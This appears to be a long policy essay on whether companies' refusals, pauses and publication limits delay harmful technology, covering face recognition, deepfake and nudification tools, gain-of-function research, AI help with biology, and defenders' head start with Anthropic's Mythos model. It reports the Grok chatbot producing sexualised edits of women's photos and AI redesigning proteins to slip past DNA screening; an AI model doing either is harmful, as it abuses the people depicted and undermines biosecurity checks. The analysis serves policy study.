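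Bloomberg's *Google's Cloud Unit Won't Sell a Type of Facial Recognition Tech* reported in December 2018 that Google had promised its cloud business would not offer general-purpose face recognition "before working through important technology and policy questions". Gizmodo's *Google Claims It Won't Sell Face Recognition Tech* noted that it was unclear how Google would decide when it had settled those questions. Three competitors made their own promises within a few days of each other in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

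| Company | Promise | What it did later |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | No general-purpose face recognition from Google Cloud until it has worked through open questions | Offered recognition of celebrities to approved media companies from 2019 |
| IBM, 2020 | No more general-purpose face recognition | Took a £54.7 million UK government contract, reported in 2023, for a biometrics system that includes face matching |
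| Amazon, 2020 | No police use of its face recognition service for a year | Extended the ban indefinitely in 2021; added face recognition to its Ring home cameras in 2025 |
| Microsoft, 2020 | No sales to US police until a federal law regulates the technology | Barred US police in 2024 from using OpenAI's models on its cloud for face recognition |

The companies could argue that they kept their word in each case. The term "general-purpose" allows a celebrity detector and perhaps a national biometrics system, and a ban on police use doesn't cover doorbells. Amazon's and Microsoft's promises about the police have lasted longer than many pledges, possibly because they cost the companies little revenue. Police departments were never a large part of either company's cloud business.

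The 2020 pledges probably did little to delay police use of face recognition. Many agencies already used Clearview, and a department that lost Amazon's service could switch to it. Amazon's service compared a face only with pictures the customer had loaded, while Clearview searched billions of photographs of people who had never been arrested.

### What laws changed

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, before any of these refusals. The law requires companies to get a person's consent before using their faceprint, fingerprint or voiceprint, or risk paying up to $5,000. In an interview with Hendrix, *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023), Hill said Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging feature.

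The owner of Madison Square Garden in New York uses face recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms are suing it, but it can't do this at its Chicago theatre because Illinois's biometric privacy law would require the lawyers' consent. This is the clearest evidence that the law works. The company, technology and motive are the same in both places, so the law is very likely the reason for the difference. No comparison this clear exists for a voluntary pledge. Amazon likewise left out Illinois and Texas, which also has a biometric privacy law, when it launched face recognition on its Ring cameras.

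The Illinois law also affected people outside the state. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under it, and Clearview agreed in a settlement not to sell its database to private companies or individuals. The settlement restricts Clearview much as a pledge would have, but a court can enforce it. A separate class action is ongoing. In July 2026 a court rejected a settlement and reopened a lawsuit over Clearview's data collection, according to Biometric Update.

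European regulators ruled that Clearview had acted illegally by collecting pictures of people's faces without consent, and several fined it. As of September 2023, Clearview had paid none of the fines and still had Europeans' pictures in its database. But it had stopped doing business in Europe, where it had previously run trials with police. The fines therefore kept the tool from European police, though American police could still use it to search for Europeans.

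Enforcement can take years, as it has in Britain. The country's data regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Clearview appealed, lost an important ruling in October 2025 and received permission to appeal again that December (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). It was still contesting the case in October 2026, when it argued that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026).

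Laws that rely on individuals to act have done less. Californians can ask Clearview to delete their pictures, but fewer than 1,000 did so in two years. Companies can also choose where to be based. Fortune's *After Clearview, more bad actors in A.I. facial recognition might show up* (2021) warned of copycats beyond the reach of American law, citing PimEyes as an example. Hill later found that PimEyes had its headquarters in the United Arab Emirates, its legal services in the Caribbean and its owner in Georgia. PimEyes lets people opt out, which Hill thinks is partly an attempt to avoid being shut down.

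### Imagen, DreamBooth and Stable Diffusion

Sexual deepfakes spread faster than face search because hobbyists could do most of the work on their own computers.

In May 2022 Google described Imagen, a model that makes realistic pictures from written descriptions. Google did not release the code or a public demonstration, because people could misuse the model and some of the training images were pornographic or racist. Three months later, on 22 August, Stability AI and its academic partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that could run on a good home computer. Users could switch off its filter for sexual images by changing a line or two of code.

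Three days after that, researchers at Google and Boston University published DreamBooth, a method for training an image generator to depict a particular person, pet or object. The user pairs three to five photographs of the subject with a rare word, and further training adjusts the generator until that word produces the subject. Training on so few pictures could make the generator worse at depicting other dogs or people, so the training also includes pictures of ordinary ones that it generated itself. The paper mostly shows dogs and household objects, but it acknowledges that people could use images made this way to mislead others.

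Google did not publish DreamBooth's code, and it built the method on Imagen, a model nobody outside the company could use. Within weeks, though, a programmer had posted a version that worked with Stable Diffusion. It reused code from Textual Inversion, a similar but weaker technique that other researchers had released earlier in August. People could have made rough likenesses with Textual Inversion even if Google had never published the DreamBooth paper, but the paper probably made convincing ones possible some months sooner.

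By the end of 2022 hobbyists were also using LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. This needs less memory and produces a small file, so people could easily share a model of one person's face and body.

### Models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 of these files with the tag "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. The tag almost always meant that the model made realistic pictures of a particular person. Users had downloaded these files 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were not well known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

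Only 2,804 users had uploaded these models, so each uploader's work was downloaded about 5,300 times on average. One user had posted 975 models. The uploaders received roughly $1,500 in tips altogether, so few of them can have done it for money. A company's pledge not to sell a product has no influence on people who give it away.

Hawkins and colleagues also examined 15,349 models based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open-weight generator. Of the 2,083 that depicted real people, 96% depicted women. Deepfakes made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion models and 29% of the Flux models. Uploads to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, which suggests that better open generators make deepfakes better and more common.

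Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they can't say how many of the models were used to make pornography. About 15% of the models were tagged "sexy" and very few were tagged "nude", but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags.

The hosting sites' rules seem to have made some difference. Hugging Face prohibited content depicting people without their consent, and it hosted 197 of the 2,083 deepfake models. Civitai had no such rule for models and hosted the rest. The sites attract different users, which probably explains part of the gap. But Civitai did forbid realistic models of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found none.

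In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned AI models of real people altogether. Users had saved many of them, and within two months the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face.

### What an app adds

Making a deepfake became easier at each step between DreamBooth and an app.

| What is available | What the user still needs | Who can use it |
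|---|---|---|
| The DreamBooth paper | An image generator, programming skill and a powerful graphics card | Specialists |
| Stable Diffusion and training code | About 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and perhaps 15 minutes | Hobbyists |
| A finished model of a named person | A computer that can run the generator | Anyone who can follow instructions, but only for people somebody has already modelled |
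| A "nudification" app | One photograph and sometimes a small fee | Almost anyone |

A nudification app turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It needs no training on that person, so a teenager can use it on a classmate who isn't famous enough for a hobbyist to train a model on.

These apps are older than Stable Diffusion. An anonymous programmer built DeepNude on an image-conversion method that university researchers had published with code. The app became widely known in June 2019, and the programmer withdrew it within days, saying that people were too likely to misuse it. The refusal appears to have been sincere, but it had almost no effect because customers already had copies, and others soon shared them and built similar services.

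By 2024 the business was large. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites that August and counted more than 200 million visits to the sites in six months. That is over 13 times the number of downloads of Civitai's celebrity models in more than two years, though visits and downloads aren't directly comparable.

When a published method is this easy to turn into an app, so many small developers could do it that one company's refusal hardly changes the chance that someone will.

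### The case for refusing anyway

That argument leaves out audience size. A company with an enormous audience can cause far more misuse than a start-up selling the same product, because its users don't have to go looking for it.

Around New Year 2026, users found that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, would edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less, and that they could ask for this in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Nudification apps had been easy to find for years, so Grok mainly removed the small effort of finding one and the embarrassment of paying for it. X restricted the feature after regulators in several countries objected.

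By the same reasoning, Google's and Facebook's refusals may have prevented much casual face searching, though they did not stop stalkers willing to pay PimEyes. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told Allyn that the large companies' reluctance "when there's so much money to be made" shows how dangerous the technology is. Legislators can use that argument too, since a ban is harder to call extreme when Google has already declined to sell the product.

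There is less evidence that refusals led to laws. Illinois passed its biometric privacy law in 2008, three years before Schmidt spoke. European regulators investigated Clearview after Hill exposed it, and she thinks Congress might also have acted if not for the pandemic. Microsoft supported a Washington State law on government use of face recognition, which passed in March 2020, but the American Civil Liberties Union opposed it as too weak. In these cases, legislators seem to have responded more to a scandal about a company that sold the product than to other companies' refusal to sell it.

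The European Union's ban on nudification apps, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, also came after the Grok scandal. Legislators added it to the AI Act through an amendment that took effect in July, and it also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Authorities can obstruct an app's access to the customers, advertising and, usually, payment services it needs, but the ban can't remove image generators from people's computers. Operators may move abroad, as PimEyes did. That would make them harder to fine, but authorities could still restrict them through app stores and card payments more easily than they could stop a hobbyist running a generator at home.

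Competition can also end large companies' refusals. Analysts told Allyn in 2023 that the technology giants would eventually have to offer face search, just as they had rushed out chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add a feature to its smart glasses that would tell wearers who they were looking at, much like the baseball-cap prototype.

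## Gain-of-function research: what pauses and publication limits achieved

Unlike Google and Facebook, virologists who make viruses more dangerous in order to study them usually have no product they could refuse to sell. They publish what they find, so a promise not to commercialise the work would not withhold anything. The disputes in virology have therefore been about whether to publish the results and whether to do the experiments at all.

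CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes gain-of-function research as the study of infectious agents or toxins altered to increase their ability to cause disease, spread or infect new hosts. Scientists do it to predict how viruses may evolve and to design vaccines. But the term can also mean any change that gives an organism a new property, which includes much ordinary biology, as Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Perhaps only a dozen laboratories worldwide do the kind that causes alarm, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024).

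### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. Two research groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether H5N1 could ever cause a human pandemic. In 2011 each group produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people.

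Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, before either group had published a paper (*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*). Other virologists then knew that it could be done, much as rival laboratories knew after GPT-3 that a very large language model was worth the money.

The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board unanimously advised publishing the conclusions but leaving out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the work. This advice was made public on 20 December 2011. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, reprints a statement in which the board's members called it "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences".

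The advice was not binding. Gottron and Shea (2012) note in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* that the US health department had no authority over journals and had already failed once to persuade a publisher not to print a worrying paper. Fouchier had also sent his Dutch research to an American journal, *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his American research to a British one, *Nature*. Both journals nevertheless delayed the papers during the debate.

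On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. US government agencies agreed to observe it. The following month, 22 experts met at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva, read the full and redacted papers under tight security, and favoured publishing them in full later. They also extended the pause.

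At the end of March the NSABB reversed its December advice. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had made him obtain an export licence for the manuscript. Counting from the December advice, the dispute kept the details out of print for about four and a half months for Kawaoka's paper and six for Fouchier's.

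### Why the redacted version failed

The board had always wanted some people to have the details. Health officials could use them to watch for dangerous strains in wild birds and poultry, and the journals would consider cutting the papers only if such people could still get the full versions. That required somebody to decide who qualified, deliver the material to laboratories in many countries, and keep it secret.

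Nobody could be found to do this. The WHO group concluded that there was no practical way to limit access at short notice, and in late March the US government told the board that it was still looking for one. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on". Limiting access also posed a diplomatic problem. Under a 2011 agreement, countries with bird flu outbreaks share virus samples and receive some of the benefits of the research in return. Gottron and Shea point out that some of those countries might have stopped sending samples if the results had been withheld from them.

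Redaction might not have hidden much. The WHO group observed that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could have worked out what had been removed without much difficulty. Withholding the code for a published AI method has the same weakness.

Logistics were only part of the reason for the reversal. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) says the majority had also come to think that the altered viruses were less dangerous than they first seemed, and that the results would help surveillance. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could still help someone do harm in the near term. Even the majority said there was a critical need for a way to share sensitive results selectively.

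*Nature*'s editors went the other way and decided that they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to a paper in future. The board meanwhile tried to say when withholding does make sense. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) proposed four tests:

- the work creates a strain that could cause substantial harm;
- the harm could come soon;
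- treatments or other defences are missing or weak;
- misuse would take little further information and no rare expertise.

The third test gives a delay an end point, because researchers can publish once a vaccine or treatment is widely available. The fourth is the hardest to judge, and much of the later argument about biology and AI depends on it.

### Did the work stop?

The researchers' pause lasted a year instead of the planned 60 days. When it ended in January 2013, its leaders said that the conditions for resuming were in place in some countries and nearly in place in others. A month later, the US health department issued its own rules for funding gain-of-function experiments, and more restrictions followed.

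| Measure | Whom it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pause, January 2012 to January 2013 | The 39 who signed, and US agencies | They agreed not to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals |
| Funding pause, October 2014 to December 2017 | Anyone doing this work with US government money | 21 projects stopped, of which NIH later let 10 continue |
| Case-by-case review, December 2017 to May 2025 | Projects funded by the US health department | Four reviewed: two approved with changes, one funded in part, one refused |
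| Executive order, May 2025 onwards | Anyone doing this work with US government money | 40 projects suspended, and still suspended in September 2026 |

The 2014 pause followed a string of accidents at government laboratories, including the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox. None of them involved an altered virus, but they made people doubt that even the best laboratories could contain one. The pause applied to experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It did stop work, since about half the affected projects never got an exemption. Two of the frozen projects were reviewed and approved in 2018, so the restrictions delayed them by around four years, far longer than the few months that redaction delayed readers of the bird flu papers.

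Under the review system that replaced the pause, a project had to meet eight criteria, including that the virus it would create must be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls an earlier version of this criterion the "No Blue Sky" principle. The reasoning is that a virus that would never arise outside a laboratory can cause an outbreak only by escaping from one, so studying it has little benefit.

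Only four projects went through the review in seven years, which surprised people who had helped to design it. Epstein compares this with a survey of biosafety professionals in which 63 of 361 said their institution did research that might create such a virus. Some of them probably misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same place. But even if nine in ten were mistaken, that would leave six, more than the four projects reviewed. Either many biosafety staff don't know what the rule covers, or much of the work went on without anyone labelling it as needing review.

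The best-known quarrel over a label concerns bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH helped to fund. NIH decided that the project fell outside both the 2014 pause and the later review, although it did attach a condition requiring the laboratory to stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than the original. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research and Anthony Fauci, then a senior NIH official, insisted that it was not. Epstein thinks they were using the term differently. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, and Fauci meant work that required the special review. (NIH says the viruses in that project were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.)

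There is less evidence that the restrictions pushed research abroad. The funding pause applied to US-funded work in any country, including the Netherlands, but not to foreign laboratories using their own funds. Nobody seems to have counted how many independently funded projects started or moved abroad because of the pause. The field has only about a dozen laboratories, so even a few moves would matter, and they would be easy to miss.

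### Horsepox: one refusal after another, then publication

In January 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Noyce, Lederman and Evans, who had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed extinct. David Evans's laboratory at the University of Alberta did this for about $100,000, using DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not known to threaten people, but critics objected that the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox, which is also extinct in nature and killed around three in ten people who caught it.

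Two leading journals had turned the paper down, *Science* partly because of the extra security review it would have needed. *PLOS ONE*'s reviewers for dual-use research, research that others could misuse, decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. This looks like the unilateralist's curse, with the most optimistic journal deciding for all three. The refusals delayed publication by some months at most. They came too late to keep the main finding secret, because Evans had told a WHO committee about the work in November 2016 and *Science*'s news section had reported it the following July.

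None of the American rules in force at the time applied. The laboratory was in Canada and the money was private.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, one day before a stricter review policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but it took more than 14 months.

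The new policy (United States Government, 2026) bans federal money for research that makes a biological agent more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat, among other outcomes, if this could have serious consequences for society. It also bans bringing back an extinct agent, which might well have covered horsepox. An independent board, rather than the agency that wants to fund the research, reviews doubtful cases. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

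According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require new legislation. For now, institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report their privately funded projects of this kind once a year, while those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar checks. A company like Tonix could still pay a foreign university to do much the same work again.

Two scientists who disagree about how dangerous this research is have both criticised the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks the policy could turn out either too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage infectious disease research generally. The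 suspensions that followed the 2025 order give their worry some basis. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a translation from *Science*, reports that about half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, and that others studied antibodies without live pathogens. The new definition seems to cover some projects that pose hardly any danger, whereas the old one covered four projects in seven years.

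The suspensions last until the review board exists and agencies have issued their guidance. The policy gives two different deadlines for the guidance, 120 days and 180 days, so the projects could stay suspended into 2027.

Purely computational research is mostly exempt. Scientists may use federal money to build AI models for biology, and even to design new biological agents on a computer, unless a country or institution on a US list of concern is involved. The restrictions begin when someone plans to make such an agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will instead set up a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

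### Whether instructions are enough

That distinction between design and manufacture makes sense only if manufacture is hard. Gottron and Shea wrote in 2012 that reproducing the modified flu virus would take further knowledge and skill, even with the methods published.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the most thorough case for this view in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of past weapons programmes. Even with written protocols for producing anthrax, the Soviet Union had to bring in experienced staff and took years to get a new plant at Stepnogorsk working. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, had money and trained scientists but is not known to have killed anyone with a biological weapon. Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of this to secrecy, bad management and staff turnover, which stop people from learning from one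 another. These skills also disappear when a team breaks up.

MacKenzie and Spinardi had made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), drawing on interviews with American bomb designers. Later countries were not much quicker to build a bomb than the first, as they should have been if written knowledge were enough. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union needed four years from August 1945, even with a detailed description of the American design from its spies, and Britain needed nearly six from its decision in January 1947, although British scientists had worked on the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped designing for long enough, their skills would fade, and the bomb could in a sense be uninvented.

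The nuclear dates are weaker evidence than they look, because those countries also had to produce uranium or plutonium, which alone takes years. In an American experiment in the 1960s, a few young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible bomb design from public sources in under three years, but they never had to build it. Perhaps written knowledge helps people a lot with designing something but much less with building it.

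The horsepox synthesis is ambiguous evidence of how much skill such work requires. In his WHO presentation, Evans said it needed no exceptional skill, money or time. But he had studied this family of viruses for decades, which makes him a poor judge of what a beginner would find difficult.

### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

AI models are now good at the kind of question that used to require an experienced colleague. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) consists of questions about fixing practical problems in the laboratory. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 44%. If tacit knowledge were only unwritten advice, models like o3 could already supply much of it.

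A laboratory trial found a much smaller effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 beginners a set of harmless tasks that together resembled the steps of working with a virus. Half could use AI models, and the other half could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group (just under 7%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (which would mean AI made success less likely) to 2.62.

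So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit for the whole sequence. The result is evidence against a large benefit, at least for beginners using the models of summer 2025. Those models are now well out of date, a problem Anthropic also had with long laboratory trials. It is also unclear how the result applies to a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill, who is probably the person to worry about most.

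Automation could matter more than advice, because nobody needs to have learned the handling by hand if a machine does it. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, had cut the cost of a standard way of making proteins by 40%, while people did little more than prepare and load supplies. However, this was routine chemistry in a well-equipped commercial facility whose owner knows its customers.

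### Toxic molecules and disguised proteins

Researchers who combine AI with biology or chemistry have had to decide what to withhold even when nobody has made a physical substance. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes one such case. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had an AI model that proposed new drugs and avoided toxic ones. For a conference on weapons control, its scientists had the model favor toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted to be more toxic.

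The company published the story but withheld the list of molecules, which probably achieved little by itself. A chemist with similar software could produce another list in an afternoon, and someone without the skill to run the software would be unlikely to manage the chemistry. Few people could use the list but not produce one, so in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms the Goldilocks zone for the list is narrow. The predictions were also untested, and many of the molecules may be harmless or impossible to make. Still, the authors lost nothing by withholding the list, since their warning did not depend on it.

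The second case involved much more planning. Companies that make custom DNA check orders against known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a Microsoft-led team, Wittmann and colleagues, showed that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some of the checks missed them. Before *Science* published the paper, the team told the screening companies and spent months working with them to update their tools. The updated tools caught an average of 97% of the versions judged most likely to work.

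The paper left out the most sensitive data and code, which IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, holds on the authors' behalf. Applicants have to say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. The conditions are stricter for more hazardous material. An endowment pays for the service.

This is roughly what the NSABB had asked for in 2012. It was feasible this time because an organisation had agreed to run it, and because the main users were a small number of screening companies and researchers, not flu laboratories and health ministries worldwide. The months of secrecy could also be used to repair the flaw with a software update, whereas the bird flu papers had no equivalent fix. Tiered access still can't stop a capable team from redesigning proteins with public tools and finding the remaining gaps, but the team would take longer without the restricted material.

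### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Some of these lessons apply directly to AI. The Malta conference and the horsepox news show that people learn something is possible long before they can read how to do it, and restricting the paper afterwards doesn't undo that. In both fields, definitions determine what a restriction covers, and whoever applies them can interpret them so narrowly that it covers almost nothing. Restricting publication doesn't prevent laboratory accidents, just as a pledge not to sell an AI system doesn't limit the developer's internal use of it. Critics of the bird flu work who feared an escape wanted the experiments stopped, whether the results were published in full or in part.

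The comparison with gain-of-function research fails most clearly for leaks. Someone who reads a virology paper still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Leaked weights are a finished model, so Ouagrham-Gormley's barriers remain only for uses that involve physical work. MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea of uninvention also fails here, because the file still works after the people who trained the model move on.

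AI developers can offer hosted access, an option virologists lacked. In 2012, a health official could not use the details of the flu papers without also knowing them.

The other large difference is in who funds the work. NIH funded both bird flu studies, and by withdrawing its support it could halt a sizeable share of the field's work in a day, including some of it overseas. No single funder has that power over AI, where the leading developers rely on investment and sales. The 2014 pause would have gone very differently if each of the 21 projects had had paying customers. Nobody rushed to recreate what the virologists had stopped making because there was no market for more contagious flu, but a company that withholds a capable AI model can expect competitors to rush to build their own version.

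## What the delay is worth, and to whom

Criminals who get a hacking model five months late lose five months in which to use it. After that, they can do the same damage unless others have used the time to prepare. For example, software makers could fix the flaws the model would have found, which would make it less useful to the criminals.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer" and argues that society should use it to build defences.

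Toner argues that building the most capable model gets more expensive every year, while matching a fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. A government could monitor the few clusters that can train the most advanced models. But to keep a particular ability from terrorists, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, it would have to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under scrutiny because soil naturally contains a little.

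Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed tracking AI chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards to keep dangerous models from malicious actors. Toner accepts that such measures may be useful, but wants them to provide time to prepare defences, not to hold a capability back indefinitely.

A buffer gets longer if the capability spreads more slowly, which is the purpose of a pledge, or if people recognise sooner what is coming. Anthropic did some of both in April, when it restricted access to Mythos Preview and publicly described how well the model could exploit software, so even companies without access could start preparing that day.

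Many of the defences Toner suggests need no AI. They include teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect, planning for recovery after a major cyberattack, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as a sketch, not as expert advice. Most would probably take years, so a pledge that adds a few months of delay helps mainly if the work has already begun.

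*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that controlling who develops and obtains AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. A Lawfare column goes further than Toner, arguing that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own and companies' systems.

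Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will be enough. Somebody might find a technique that makes models that are already public much better at hacking, which would immediately end the buffer for that ability. The argument also covers only misuse by people, not the danger that AI systems escape control.

### The chance that defenders finish first

Suppose a developer gives selected defenders a model before releasing it to everyone. They gain a head start only if they have their protection running before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey calculates the chance of this, assuming as before that each side succeeds at a constant rate:

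μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defenders' deployment rate per year, λ is the attackers' acquisition rate and τ is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before attackers. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4) and the window lasts a year. The chance that defenders finish first within the window is 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or 11%. Keeping the model private forever would raise that only to 1/9, or 11.1%, so faster defenders would help far more than a longer window.

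The Mythos case suggests a slower rate for attackers. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If 143 days were the average wait, λ would be 365/143, or 2.55 a year, and the chance in Commey's example would rise to 16%. The table uses that rate and varies the defenders' speed. It also includes a two-week window, which is how long Z.ai itself delayed publishing the weights.

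| Defenders' average time to deploy | μ per year | Chance with a two-week window | Chance with a one-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 26 | 61% | 91% |
| Five months (Commey's baseline) | 2.5 | 9% | 49% |
| Two years | 0.5 | 2% | 16% |

One case can't establish a rate, though. If waits vary as the model assumes, a single wait of 143 days is compatible with a true average from 39 days to about 15 years (a 95% range). The 16% in the bottom row could then be anything from 5% to 38%. GLM-5.3 was also an adequate substitute for only some tasks, so how long attackers waited depended on their aims.

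The formula leaves out faulty fixes, leaks from the chosen partners and differences in how quickly organisations install protections. Commey suggests tying a window to milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of widely used open-source components, because a fixed date doesn't show whether the work is done. Commey also suggests that the developer review the decision if comparable model weights appear abroad. From then on, the window mostly holds back defenders and casual misusers.

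### What Project Glasswing fixed

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected organisations, is the best available test of how quickly defenders use a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic gave no total for the number partners had fixed, and said that publishing details too early would put users at risk.

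Some defenders moved quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox that it had found with an early version of the model, and shipped the fixes in a single release about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," wrote Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Mozilla has paid developers and decides for itself when to ship an update.

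Progress was much slower in other open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers. Coopersmith (2026) shared the company's first count with a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published a newer count in November.

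| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic had counted 421 fixes by around the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

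In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low numbers: most of the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public was still to come, some fixes go unannounced, and maintainers were overloaded. By November the 90 days had run out for everything reported in May. Even if all 629 fixes had been for those flaws, about 60% of them would still have been open after more than five months. That figure may be too high, because some of the reports were duplicates. Anthropic found many of these and stopped counting them in November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

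Anthropic also wrote in May that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, which would match the fastest defenders in the earlier table. But maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, and the average presumably leaves out the rest. The counts in May and November suggest a much lower rate. Maintainers fixed 532 flaws between those dates, while roughly 3,000 were waiting at any one time, or about 0.4 fixes a year for each waiting flaw. That is slightly slower than the slowest defenders in the table. Serious flaws probably get fixed faster than this, since some of the reports were minor or mistaken.

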